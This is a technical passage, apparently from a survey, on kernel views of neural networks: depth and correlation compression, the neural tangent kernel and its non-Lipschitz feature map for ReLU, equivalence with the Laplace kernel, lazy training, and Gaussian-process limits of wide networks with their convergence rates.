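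However, χ = 1 preserves only infinitely small distances. To see what happens to others, expand the ReLU's dual activation near 1, as Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, do:

σ̂(1 − t) = 1 − t + c·t^(3/2) + …, with c = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.300

For unit feature vectors at distance δ, the correlation is 1 − δ²/2, so t = δ²/2. Substituting this, the squared distance after the layer is

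δ² − (2/(3π))·δ³ + …

Taking the square root gives a new distance of about δ − δ²/(3π), and its reciprocal is about 1/δ + 1/(3π). Each layer therefore adds about 0.106 to the reciprocal of the distance. Starting from δ₀, after H layers

1/δ_H ≈ 1/δ₀ + H/(3π)

Once H is large, the starting distance hardly matters. Every pair of inputs that do not point in the same direction ends up about 3π/H apart, and the correlation satisfies

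1 − ρ ≈ 9π²/(2H²)

Hayou and colleagues prove this limit and show that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change only the constant. The limit is inaccurate at ordinary depths because it ignores the term 1/δ₀. For inputs that start 60 degrees apart, it gives 1 − ρ = 0.44 after ten layers, but the true value is 0.10. After a thousand layers the error is 3%.

Iterating the exact dual activation gives these feature distances:

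| Hidden layers | Inputs 90° apart | Inputs 60° apart | Inputs 10° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.414 | 1.000 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 1.168 | 0.884 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.452 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.061 |

After a hundred layers, the kernel has nearly the same value for two inputs 90 degrees apart as for two inputs 60 degrees apart. Its value for inputs 10 degrees apart is still distinguishable from these, but the feature-space distances are small for all three pairs. A function that takes the values 1 and −1 at two inputs needs a norm of at least 2/δ_H, where δ_H is the distance between their feature vectors. For perpendicular inputs, this minimum norm is 1.7 with one hidden layer and 24 with a hundred. The Lipschitz bound Lip(φ)·‖h‖ grows with the norm, although a slope of 1.4 is enough to fit the two points.

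With smooth activations on their edge of chaos, a layer reduces 1 − ρ by an amount proportional to (1 − ρ)², instead of (1 − ρ)^(3/2) for the ReLU, so 1 − ρ falls like 1/H instead of 1/H². For the tanh network at σ_w² = 1.95, the constant of proportionality in Caesar's formula is about 0.23, so a pair with correlation 0.5 still has 1 − ρ ≈ 0.04 after a hundred layers, compared with 0.003 for the ReLU. Moving along the edge to smaller weights and biases slows the compression further, but it also keeps the inputs to each tanh near zero, where tanh is almost linear.

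Daniely and colleagues prove that for every normalised activation other than the identity and its negative, repeating the layer sends all correlations strictly between −1 and 1 to the same limit, so some compression is unavoidable. They also bound the width a finite network needs for its kernel to lie within ε of the infinite-width kernel. The bound grows like H²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks of depth H, and exponentially with depth for smooth bounded activations.

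### Step networks: each layer halves the exponent

The step function has no finite χ because, as in a single layer, the squared distance between its features shrinks only in proportion to the angle between its inputs. Scaled so that identical inputs have kernel value 1, a step layer takes unit feature vectors at a small distance δ to a distance of about

√(2δ/π)

Each hidden layer takes roughly the square root of the distance between two nearby inputs, so the feature map of a network with H hidden layers is Hölder continuous with exponent 2^(−H). For two inputs that are 0.0001 apart, the distance after each of the first five layers is 0.008, 0.071, 0.21, 0.37 and 0.49. It eventually settles at 0.65, which is also the limit for inputs that start far apart. This is an extreme form of chaos, since the chaotic tanh network needs about 46 layers to reach the separation that this network reaches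 in two.

The same square roots also enlarge the function space. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that the RKHS of a step network with random biases is the Sobolev space of order m/2 + 2^(−H), so the required smoothness falls towards m/2 as depth grows. Sobolev spaces of order m/2 or less contain unbounded functions, so they cannot be RKHSs. Bietti and Bach point out that this benefit of depth is hard to use when training more than the output weights, because the slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere and the inner weights receive no gradient.

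### The same functions at every depth

For the ReLU, depth does not change the function space. Bietti and Bach prove that the eigenvalues of a kernel on the sphere decay at a rate set by the lowest fractional power of t in the expansions of κ near 1 and −1. For one ReLU layer this is t^(3/2). Now put one layer inside another. The inner layer turns 1 − t into 1 − t + c·t^(3/2), and the outer layer turns this into

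1 − t + c·t^(3/2) + c·t^(3/2) + … = 1 − t + 2c·t^(3/2) + …

After H layers the power is still 3/2, with coefficient Hc. Because the power is unchanged, the eigenvalues decay at the same rate and the function space is the same, apart from the parity gap of a single layer without biases. Step layers behave differently because their expansion begins with t^(1/2), so composing two of them gives a t^(1/4) term.

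The same argument explains why extra layers don't change the Sobolev order for any activation with finite smoothness s of at least 1. For these activations, the expansion of the dual activation has a term linear in t, which preserves the exponents of the lower layers' fractional powers. The lowest fractional power is t^(s+1/2) at every depth.

If two kernels have the same function space, their norms agree up to constant factors, but those factors can be large. For example, when inputs are high-dimensional, such as images with 784 pixels, the function x₁ on the unit sphere has norm close to 1/√κ′(0), because the features that are linear in x enter the kernel with weight κ′(0). For ReLU networks this norm is 1.4 with one hidden layer, 5.5 with ten and about 83 with a hundred. Since Lip(φ) = 1, the Lipschitz bound for x₁ equals its norm, so with a hundred hidden layers the bound is about 83,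 while the true constant is 1.

Depth instead reduces the norms of functions of very high frequency. By Bietti and Bach's expansion, a hundred layers multiply the eigenvalues of very high even degree by about 50, which divides the norms of those harmonics by about 7. Depth thus takes weight away from simple functions, giving some of it to rough functions and most of the rest to the constant function. For high-dimensional inputs, the constant accounts for 32% of the squared length of φ(x) with one hidden layer and 99.6% with a hundred.

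These changes are mild at small depths. Bietti and Bach fitted kernel ridge regression to 50,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, using the kernels of ReLU networks with two to five weight layers. Test accuracy stayed between 98.60% and 98.67% on MNIST and between 90.75% and 90.89% on Fashion-MNIST. The two-layer kernel did slightly worse than the others on both, which they attribute to the parity gap. On synthetic data with √n random features, a network with one random hidden layer predicted better than one with two, although it had fewer weights. They conclude that the kernel view cannot explain why depth helps fully connected networks.

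Polynomial activations are an exception. Substituting one polynomial into another raises the degree, so with an activation of degree q and random biases, the space consists of all polynomials of degree up to q^H. With the activation u² + u, for instance, one hidden layer gives polynomials of degree up to 2 and three layers give polynomials of degree up to 8, so cubic functions belong to the three-layer space but not the one-layer space.

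For activations that are infinitely smooth but not polynomial, such as tanh, Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether deep and shallow networks have the same space. The spaces can differ, as they do for cosine layers with random phases. On the unit sphere with γ = 1, one such layer has the kernel exp(ρ − 1), and two layers have the kernel exp(exp(ρ − 1) − 1). The coefficient of ρ¹⁰ in the power series is about 2,200 times larger for the two-layer kernel than for the one-layer kernel, and the ratio grows without limit at higher powers. No constant factor therefore relates the two norms, and the deeper network has a strictly larger space.

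## Training the inner layers: a feature map that need not be Lipschitz

So far only the output weights have been trained, and the hidden weights have stayed at their random starting values. Gradient descent normally trains every layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a very wide network trained this way still behaves like a kernel method, but with a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK's feature map contains the features of the frozen network and adds new ones for the hidden weights. In ReLU networks, these new features make the map non-Lipschitz.

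### Lazy training

Collect all the weights of a network in one long vector W, with random starting value W₀. The gradient ∇f(x; W₀) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output at x changes when that weight changes. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(x; W₀)⟩

The right-hand side is linear in W − W₀, though not in x, so it is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient at initialisation.

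For a wide network the approximation is good because no weight has to move far. Take one hidden layer without biases,

f(x) = √(2/N) · (v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_N σ(w_N·x))

with all weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The derivative of f with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√N. If each of the N neurons moves its weights by about 1/√N, the N small effects add up to a change of order 1 in the output, which is enough to fit the data. At width 10,000, weights of typical size 1 move by about 0.01. The second-order terms that the linear approximation ignores have size (1/√N)·(1/N) per neuron, so together they are of order 1/√N and vanish as the width grows. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

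Jacot and colleagues prove that, at initialisation, the inner product of the gradients at x and at y converges to a fixed kernel, the NTK, for any Lipschitz activation. They also prove that the kernel stays at this limit during training if the activation is twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative. The ReLU does not meet this condition, but they add that the condition does not seem to be strictly necessary.

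If the loss is the squared error, the outcome of training has a closed form. Let K be the matrix of NTK values on the training inputs, t the targets and f₀ the random function that the network computes before training. After long training the network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), with α = K⁻¹(t − f₀)

where the f₀ inside the bracket stands for its values at the training inputs. Training thus adds to f₀ the minimum-norm interpolant of whatever f₀ gets wrong. Along the way, the part of the error that lies in a direction with eigenvalue μ shrinks like exp(−μ · time), so gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

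### The gradient features of a ReLU layer

For the network above, the derivatives are

with respect to vⱼ: √(2/N) · σ(wⱼ·x)

with respect to wⱼ: √(2/N) · vⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x) · x

The second line is a vector with d entries, one for each coordinate of wⱼ. Multiplying the gradients at x and y and summing over all neurons gives

(2/N) · Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·y) + (x·y) · (2/N) · Σⱼ vⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·y)

As N grows, both sums become averages, and vⱼ² averages to 1. For unit inputs at angle θ, with u = x·y = cos θ, the limit is

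k(x, y) = κ₁(u) + uκ₀(u)

κ₁(u) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π and κ₀(u) = (π − θ)/π

The term κ₁ comes from the output weights and is twice the ReLU kernel of the frozen layer because of the factor 2 in the network. The term uκ₀ comes from the hidden weights. The same factor makes κ₀ twice the step kernel, which appears because the derivative of a ReLU is a step. For inputs of other lengths, the kernel is k times ‖x‖‖y‖. Two unit inputs 60 degrees apart have κ₁ = 0.609 and uκ₀ = 0.333, so their kernel value is 0.942, compared with 2 for identical inputs.

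### Why the map is not Lipschitz

Write Φ(x) for the feature vector of the NTK. Move a unit input x by a small angle θ to y. As in a step layer, a random neuron switches on or off between the two inputs with probability θ/π. When it does, its block of d gradient entries jumps between zero and √(2/N)·vⱼ·x, however small the move. These jumps add up to a squared distance of 2θ/π. All the other changes are proportional to θ and contribute only about 2θ² to the squared distance, so for small angles the jumps dominate:

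‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² ≈ 2θ/π + 2θ²

| Angle | Input distance | Distance in output-weight features | Distance in hidden-weight features | Distance in all features | All features ÷ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 0.884 | 1.155 | 1.454 | 1.45 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.374 | 0.411 | 2.36 |
| 1° | 0.0175 | 0.0174 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 6.20 |
| 0.01° | 0.000175 | 0.000175 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 | 60.4 |

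Bietti and Mairal state that the feature map of κ₁ is 1-Lipschitz, so the distance between two output-weight features never exceeds the distance between the inputs. This agrees with the constant γ/√2 for a frozen ReLU layer, because γ = 1 here and doubling the kernel multiplies all feature distances by √2. For the full NTK, they prove that the ratio in the last column has no upper limit, even on the unit sphere. The RKHS therefore contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. The pair in the last row gives one whose Lipschitz constant is at least 60.

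They also prove a weaker guarantee,

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖

which on the unit sphere reads √‖x − y‖ + 2‖x − y‖. For inputs one degree apart the bound is 0.167, and the true distance is 0.108. The square root is unavoidable, since for very close inputs the true distance is about 0.80·√‖x − y‖. On a ball of radius R the guarantee makes Φ Hölder-1/2 continuous with constant (1 + 2√2)·√R. The step features alone have no such constant near the origin, but in the NTK each step comes multiplied by x, so the jumps shrink as the input does.

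*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021), which studies image generators trained against a second network, disputes this negative result. It points out that k(·, y) is Lipschitz for any fixed y, in theory and in numerical tests, and concludes that Bietti and Mairal made a mistake. But their theorem concerns the feature map, which is not Lipschitz even though each k(·, y) is. On the unit sphere, k(·, y) has norm √2 and a slope of at most 1.32. The steep functions are rescaled differences between two such functions. When x and y are a small angle θ apart, k(·, x) − k(·, y) has a slope of about 2/π between them but a norm of only about √(2θ/π). Rescaling it to norm 1 divides its slope by this norm, so the slope grows without limit as θ shrinks.

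*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* also claims that k(·, y) is differentiable at y. This is wrong, because near y the function is approximately 2 − θ/π, a cone with its tip at y. The paper's calculation multiplies κ′(u), which grows like 1/(π sin θ), by the vector y − (x·y)x, which is assumed to vanish faster than sin θ. For unit inputs, the length of that vector is exactly sin θ, so the length of the product tends to 1/π instead of zero.

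### Which activations keep it Lipschitz

For a general activation σ, let σ̂ be its dual activation, so that the derivative σ̂′ is the dual of σ′. On the unit sphere, the NTK of one hidden layer without biases (and without the factor 2) is σ̂(u) + uσ̂′(u). By the formula for kernels on the sphere, Lip(Φ)² is the derivative of this function at u = 1, which is

Lip(Φ)² = 2γ₁ + γ₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the mean squares of σ′(Z) and σ″(Z) for a standard normal Z. The feature map is Lipschitz exactly when γ₂ is finite. The second derivative of the ReLU is an infinitely high spike at zero, so γ₂ is infinite. With the hidden layer frozen, the constant is √γ₁, which involves only the first derivative. Training the hidden weights therefore costs one derivative.

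The Sobolev orders follow the same pattern. For an activation of finite smoothness s ≥ 1, Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that the NTK's function space on the sphere has order

m/2 + s − 1/2

which is one less than with frozen hidden layers. This holds at every depth if the network trains biases, even biases that start at zero. Without biases it holds from two hidden layers upwards, if the activation is neither even nor odd. All functions in the space are Lipschitz when the order exceeds m/2 + 1, and for whole numbers s that means s ≥ 2.

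| Activation | s | Order, hidden layers frozen | Lipschitz? | Order, all layers trained | Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, one hidden layer | 0 | m/2 + 1/2 | no | NTK undefined | – |
| ReLU, SELU | 1 | m/2 + 3/2 | yes | m/2 + 1/2 | no |
| ELU with α = 1, squared ReLU | 2 | m/2 + 5/2 | yes | m/2 + 3/2 | yes |
| tanh, GELU, softplus | ∞ | every order | yes | every order | yes |

Leaving out the biases does not make the feature map of a ReLU network with one hidden layer Lipschitz, because the even functions in its space still have order m/2 + 1/2.

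For smooth activations, Bietti and Mairal bound Lip(Φ) on the unit sphere by the square root of the larger of γ₀ + γ₁ and 2γ₁ + γ₂, where γ₀ is the mean square of σ(Z). For the softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth relative of the ReLU, they report a constant of about 1.75, using the values 2.31, 0.74 and 0.11 for γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂. These values cannot be right, because the derivative of the softplus lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2, so γ₁ is at most 1/2. All three are too large by a factor of √(2π), the normalising constant of the normal distribution. The correct values are about 0.92, 0.29 and 0.045, which lower the bound to 1.10. This bound is still not tight, because the term γ₀ + γ₁ allows for changes in the length of the input, which is fixed on the sphere. The exact constant is √(2γ₁ + γ₂), which is 0.79 for the softplus and 1.11 for tanh.

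The Lipschitz constant can be finite but large. The function log(1 + e^(ct))/c is as smooth as the softplus but approaches the ReLU as c grows. Its γ₂ is about 0.066c for large c, so Lip(Φ) is 2.8 at c = 100 and 26 at c = 10,000. At c = 10,000 the activation's graph looks almost identical to the ReLU's, and the two feature maps also behave alike except on pairs of inputs that are very close together.

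### What the rougher map can approximate

The features that spoil the Lipschitz property also enlarge the function space. For inputs with d coordinates, Bietti and Mairal show that the eigenvalues of the ReLU NTK decay like ℓ^(−d) for even degrees ℓ, compared with ℓ^(−d−2) for κ₁. The terms at high frequencies come almost entirely from the hidden weights. On the circle (d = 2), one can work out the eigenvalues exactly. For even ℓ ≥ 2, the NTK's eigenvalue is (ℓ² + 3)/2 times that of κ₁, which gives these norms:

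| Function on the circle | Norm, hidden layer frozen (κ₁) | Norm, both layers trained (NTK) |
|---|---|---|
| √2·cos 2θ | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| √2·cos 4θ | 23.6 | 7.6 |
| √2·cos 6θ | 55 | 12.4 |
| √2·cos 20θ | 627 | 44 |
| one ReLU neuron, max(cos θ, 0) | infinite | 0.84 |

The norm grows linearly with frequency when both layers are trained, rather than quadratically as it does when the hidden layer is frozen. Training both layers also lets gradient descent learn high frequencies faster. For example, it learns the component cos 20θ about 200 times faster if the training inputs cover the circle evenly.

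The last row also shows that a space whose feature map is not Lipschitz can contain a Lipschitz function with a small norm. A single ReLU neuron has Lipschitz constant 1 and, on the circle, a norm of only 0.84 under the NTK. From d = 3 upwards, however, the neuron is outside the NTK's space as well.

Bietti and Mairal use the slower decay to improve Bach's bound for approximating functions on the sphere that are even and Lipschitz. With norm at most R, the guaranteed error is of order R^(−2/(d−2)) for the NTK, compared with R^(−2/d) for κ₁, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten coordinates, and ignoring that factor, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times the norm for the NTK and 32 times for κ₁.

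So training the hidden layer improves accuracy but reduces smoothness, and by this measure the gain in accuracy fades in high dimension. For images with 784 pixels, the NTK's space has Sobolev order 392 and the frozen layer's has order 393. Both spaces are tiny, and even for the NTK the bound on the norm grows by a factor of 2³⁹¹ each time the error is halved. The kernels still differ in how they divide the squared length of their feature vectors. For high-dimensional inputs, features of degree 3 and above account for 10% of the squared length in the NTK and 2.3% in κ₁.

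The rougher map also lets a function fit contradictory data with a smaller norm. Fitting targets of 1 and −1 at two inputs a small distance δ apart takes a norm of at least about 2/δ for κ₁ but only 2.5/√δ for the NTK, or 20,000 versus 250 at δ = 0.0001. Bietti and Mairal expect the NTK's larger function space to help when data are plentiful and to hurt when they are scarce.

### The same functions as the Laplace kernel

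The ReLU NTK and the much older and simpler Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − y‖) both have a sharp peak at θ = 0, with a term proportional to θ near it. In *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) proved that the two kernels have the same function space on the sphere when the ReLU network has one hidden layer and trained biases, because the eigenvalues of both kernels are positive and decay like ℓ^(−d). They also proved that a deeper network's function space is at least as large, and conjectured that it is the same. Their numerical eigenvalues for a network with six weight layers fitted the conjecture. On a logarithmic plot, the eigenvalues of both kernels had slopes of −1.94 on the circle and −2.75 on the ordinary sphere.

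Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved the conjecture. They write each kernel as a power series in u = x·y with nonnegative coefficients. One kernel's space contains another's if subtracting the second kernel from some multiple of the first leaves a kernel. On the sphere, this holds if every coefficient of that multiple is at least as large as the second kernel's. The sharp peak at u = 1 determines how fast the coefficients fall. For both kernels the coefficient of uⁿ falls like n^(−3/2), so a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel exceeds the NTK in every coefficient.

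The NTK's switching neurons thus make its feature map non-Lipschitz, as heavy-tailed frequencies do for the Laplace kernel. Matérn kernels have Lipschitz feature maps when ν is above 1, and the NTK of an activation with smoothness s corresponds to the Matérn kernel with ν = s − 1/2. The ReLU has s = 1, so its NTK corresponds to ν = 1/2, which is the Laplace kernel.

Having the same space doesn't mean having the same norm, and here depth matters. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the NTK of the layers below by a factor κ₀, which is about 1 − θ/π for close inputs, and then adds the kernel of the newest layer. Summing the peaks, as in the expansion by Chen and Xu, and dividing by the kernel's value for identical inputs leaves

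1 − Hθ/(2π)

for H hidden layers and very small θ. Near its peak, the NTK therefore looks like a Laplace kernel with c = H/(2π), which is 0.16 for one hidden layer and 1.6 for ten. Scaled to length 1, the feature vectors of two inputs one degree apart are about 0.07 apart with one hidden layer and 0.24 with ten. If only the output weights train, the distance is at most 0.0175 at any depth.

Geifman and colleagues also note that the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel and the NTK differ even after correcting for shift and scale, so the two methods make slightly different predictions from the same data. Off the sphere, the Laplace kernel depends only on x − y, whereas the NTK of a network without biases grows in proportion to the lengths of both inputs. These differences had little effect in Geifman and colleagues' experiments once the data were normalised.

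### Images under small deformations

Euclidean distance is often a poor measure of how different two images are. Shifting a handwritten digit by two pixels can change many pixel values, but it is still the same digit. For images, a more useful kind of smoothness is stability to deformations. A deformation moves the content at each point of an image by a small displacement, which can vary across the image. It is described by the largest displacement T and the largest rate D at which the displacement changes from point to point. A pure shift has D = 0, and enlarging an image by 1% has D = 0.01.

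Convolutional networks suit this question, because each layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image and then pools, meaning that it averages over neighbouring positions. Let H be the number of convolutional layers and S the scale of the pooling up to the last layer. For the kernel one gets by training only the output weights, Mairal, in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part II*, gives the following bound on how far the feature vector of an image x moves:

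(C₁(1 + H)·D + C₂·T/S) · ‖x‖

For the NTK of a convolutional ReLU network, Bietti and Mairal prove a bound of the form

(C₃H^(7/4)·√D + C₄H²·D + C₅√(H + 1)·T/S) · ‖x‖

Both bounds hold for D up to 1/2, and in both, more pooling makes the features less sensitive to shifts. Only the NTK's bound has a term with √D, which comes from the κ₀ features in each layer. If D becomes 100 times smaller, the first bound's deformation term shrinks by a factor of 100, while the leading term of the NTK's bound shrinks only by a factor of 10. The NTK's bound also grows faster with depth, in part because the length of its feature vector grows like √(H + 1). Small filters help more than having few layers. For images, the constant C₄ grows like the cube of the filter size relative to the pooling scale.

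These are upper bounds, and a loose bound could grow like √D even if the true distance does not. Bietti and Mairal therefore measured the distances on handwritten digits from Infinite MNIST, a dataset of digits with artificial deformations. They used two exact kernels of a network with two hidden convolutional layers: the kernel for training only the output weights, and the NTK. For each kernel, they compared the average relative distance between a digit and its deformed copies with its distance to other digits. For small deformations, the NTK distance grew like a square root and the output-weight distance grew linearly, as the theory suggests. The NTK's relative distances were also larger overall. The convolutional NTK is therefore measurably less stable to small deformations, though it still changes continuously.

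### Where lazy training stops describing networks

Lazy training depends on how the network scales its output. With a factor of 1/√N, each neuron has to move by only about 1/√N to change the output by 1. With a factor of 1/N, the derivative with respect to each weight is √N times smaller, so each neuron must move by an amount of order 1. The neurons then turn towards different features, even at infinite width. Holzmüller and Schölpple therefore treat the kernel limit as the consequence of one particular parametrisation.

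The loss function also affects whether the network stays in the lazy regime. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the target probability is exactly 1, this loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so no finite output is optimal. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, credit work from 2025 with showing that the growing outputs eventually carry the weights out of the lazy regime. They prove that either of two changes prevents this. One is a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, and in their experiments even a small penalty was enough. The other is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. With two classes and a target of 0.95, for example, the loss is lowest when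 the two outputs differ by log 19, or about 2.9, so the outputs need not keep growing. Under either change, the network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times (log N)^c/√N, for some constant c, at every input and at every time during training. The proof assumes smooth activations, the same ones for which the NTK's feature map is Lipschitz on the sphere.

Even where the linearisation is accurate, its kernel is fixed and cannot adapt its features to the data, which is much of what makes trained networks useful. As Bietti and Mairal point out, neurons in the early layers of image networks typically move to become detectors of edges and stripes, which lazy training doesn't explain. This limitation matters most when the target depends on a few directions in a high-dimensional input. The kernel's features are spread evenly over all directions, whatever the data, while neurons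 that can turn can align with the few directions that matter.

Lazy training also does not explain why depth helps, because the function space of a ReLU NTK with biases is the same at every depth, as is that of the frozen-layer kernel. Once the hidden weights have moved far from initialization, the gradient features have changed too, so the Lipschitz or Hölder constant of the initial feature map no longer bounds how fast the trained network's output can change with its input.

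## Random networks as draws from a Gaussian process

Lazy training adds a correction to f₀, the random function that a network computes before its first update. This function is approximately a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel of the frozen layers. Such a draw almost never belongs to the kernel's RKHS, so the bound Lip(h) ≤ Lip(φ)·‖h‖ does not limit its Lipschitz constant, and we must measure its steepness another way.

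### One hidden layer

Draw the output weights v₁, …, v_N independently, with mean 0 and variance 1, along with the hidden weights and biases:

f(x) = (1/√N) · (v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_N σ(w_N·x + b_N))

For a fixed input x, f(x) is a sum of N independent terms, each with mean zero and variance k(x, x)/N. By the central limit theorem, f(x) tends to a Gaussian with variance k(x, x). For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the combination c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ) is also a sum of N independent terms, one per neuron, so it also tends to a Gaussian. A random vector is jointly Gaussian exactly when every such combination of its entries is Gaussian, so in the limit the outputs at x₁, …, xₙ are jointly Gaussian.

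Their covariance needs no limit. Two different neurons contribute nothing to E[f(x)f(y)], because their output weights are independent with mean zero, and what remains is

E[f(x)f(y)] = E[σ(w·x + b)σ(w·y + b)] = k(x, y)

at every width. Only the shape of the distribution changes as N grows. If the output weights are Gaussian, f(x) is exactly Gaussian once the hidden layer is fixed, with variance k_N(x, x). A finite network's output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances. For any Gaussian with mean zero, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance is 3. For a ReLU layer without biases it is 3(1 + 5/N), which is 4.5 with ten neurons and 3.15 with a hundred.

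### Deep networks, and limits that are not Gaussian

In a deep network, the neurons of one layer all depend on the same random layer below, so they aren't independent and the central limit theorem does not apply directly. But once the layer below is fixed, the next layer's input sums are independent Gaussians, and the covariance of each sum across inputs is an average over the neurons below. As the lower layer widens, this average converges to the fixed kernel of the layer-by-layer recursion. The covariance then no longer depends on the random draw of the lower layer, so the neurons become independent even when that layer isn't fixed. In 2018 Lee and colleagues used this argument, widening the layers to infinity one at a time, and Matthews and colleagues proved the limit for layers that grow together.

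The weights need not be Gaussian. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) restates a theorem by Hanin for Gaussian biases and weights with finite moments of every order. Under these conditions, the network converges to the Gaussian process as a random continuous function on any closed and bounded region, not just at finitely many inputs. The biases have to be Gaussian because each neuron adds only one, so there is no sum over many biases to make their contribution Gaussian. The first layer sums only d products at any width, so the distribution of its weights still affects the kernel.

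The limit is not Gaussian if the weights have infinite variance. Suppose the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution and the network divides by N instead of √N. For a fixed hidden layer, the output is exactly Cauchy, with a scale equal to the average of |σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)|. This scale converges as N grows, so the limit is Cauchy too. It has no covariance, so it has no kernel of the usual kind. Celli reviews the general theory, in which such weights lead to stable processes, the heavy-tailed analogues of Gaussian processes.

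Gaussian behaviour also breaks down when depth grows in proportion to width. In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, each hidden layer multiplies the fourth-moment ratio by 1 + 5/N, so with H hidden layers the ratio is 3(1 + 5/N)^H. For 50 layers of width 100 it is about 34. If H/N tends to a constant a, the output at x tends to

‖x‖ · Z₁ · exp(−μ + √μ·Z₂), with μ = 5a/4

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal numbers (Celli's review gives this formula in a slightly different scaling). The exponential factor has mean square 1, but its median is exp(−μ), or 0.54 for a = 1/2. Most such networks therefore have smaller outputs than the Gaussian limit predicts, and a few have much larger ones.

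### How fast finite networks approach the limit

Researchers measure how far a network is from its limit with distances between probability distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest mean gap between the outcomes of two distributions over all ways of pairing them, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root mean square gap.

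For a single input and Gaussian weights, the total variation and 1-Wasserstein distances between the network's output and its Gaussian limit are of order 1/N. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives matching upper and lower bounds, so this rate is the best possible. It is faster than the usual 1/√N of the central limit theorem because the output is a mixture of Gaussians. Given the hidden layer's weights, the output is Gaussian with variance k_N(x, x). This variance is off by about 1/√N, but the error averages to zero over the random weights, so only effects proportional to the squared error remain, and these are of order 1/N.

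*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) starts from a bound of order 1/√N on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the outputs of a width-N network at n fixed inputs and their Gaussian limit. It shows that for polynomial activations the bound's constant grows at most like √n. The bound is then of order √(n/N), so with 10,000 inputs it is informative only for networks wider than about 10,000 neurons. The √n arises only because the distance adds up the errors at all the inputs, and the error per input is of order 1/√N however many inputs there are. The paper can therefore extend the result to a whole region of inputs, and it obtains the rate 1/√N for the largest error anywhere in that region. Earlier results had reached this rate only on spheres.

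Their theorem covers one hidden layer with a polynomial activation. Such a network is a polynomial of bounded degree, so a fixed number of coefficients determines it at any width. For Lipschitz activations such as the ReLU, the functional bound they cite from earlier work holds on the unit sphere and shrinks slightly more slowly than N^(−1/(8d−2)). With ten input coordinates, halving that bound takes more than 2⁷⁸ times as many neurons. This slow rate is probably a limitation of the proofs, since at any fixed set of inputs the ReLU's rate does not depend on d.

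Celli makes the dependence on depth explicit for Lipschitz activations, Gaussian biases and weights with enough finite moments. At fixed depth the rate is again 1/√N, in the 1-Wasserstein distance at one input and in a distance based on convex sets at several inputs. But the constant grows so fast with depth that the theorem guarantees a Gaussian limit only if the number of hidden layers stays below (½·log₂N)^(1/3), which allows two hidden layers at a width of one million. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights at σ_w² = 2, Celli separately proves a much better bound at one input, of order √(H/N). This fits the fourth-moment ratio above, which stays close to 3 as long as H is much smaller than N.

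Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, assume only three finite moments for the weights after the first layer, but they require an activation with three bounded derivatives. This allows tanh and excludes the ReLU. They replace the weights with Gaussian ones, one layer at a time, and bound the error of each replacement. With Gaussian biases and Gaussian weights in the first layer, they obtain the rate 1/√N in total variation and 1-Wasserstein distance. For the 2-Wasserstein distance, they state a rate of about N^(−1/4) in the introduction, but the formula in their theorem gives N^(−1/8) for two or more hidden layers.

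### Bayesian prediction

Bayesian statistics treats the random network as a prior, a description of which functions are plausible before any data arrive. Suppose the targets are t = F(X) + noise, where F is a draw from the Gaussian process, X stands for the n training inputs, and the noise has variance τ². Let k_x be the list of kernel values k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ). To predict F(x), look for coefficients a such that the remainder F(x) − aᵀt is uncorrelated with t. Its covariance with t is k_x − (K + τ²I)a, which is zero for a = (K + τ²I)⁻¹k_x. Uncorrelated quantities that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so the data carry no information about the remainder. Given the data, F(x) is therefore Gaussian with

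mean k_xᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹t

variance k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k_x

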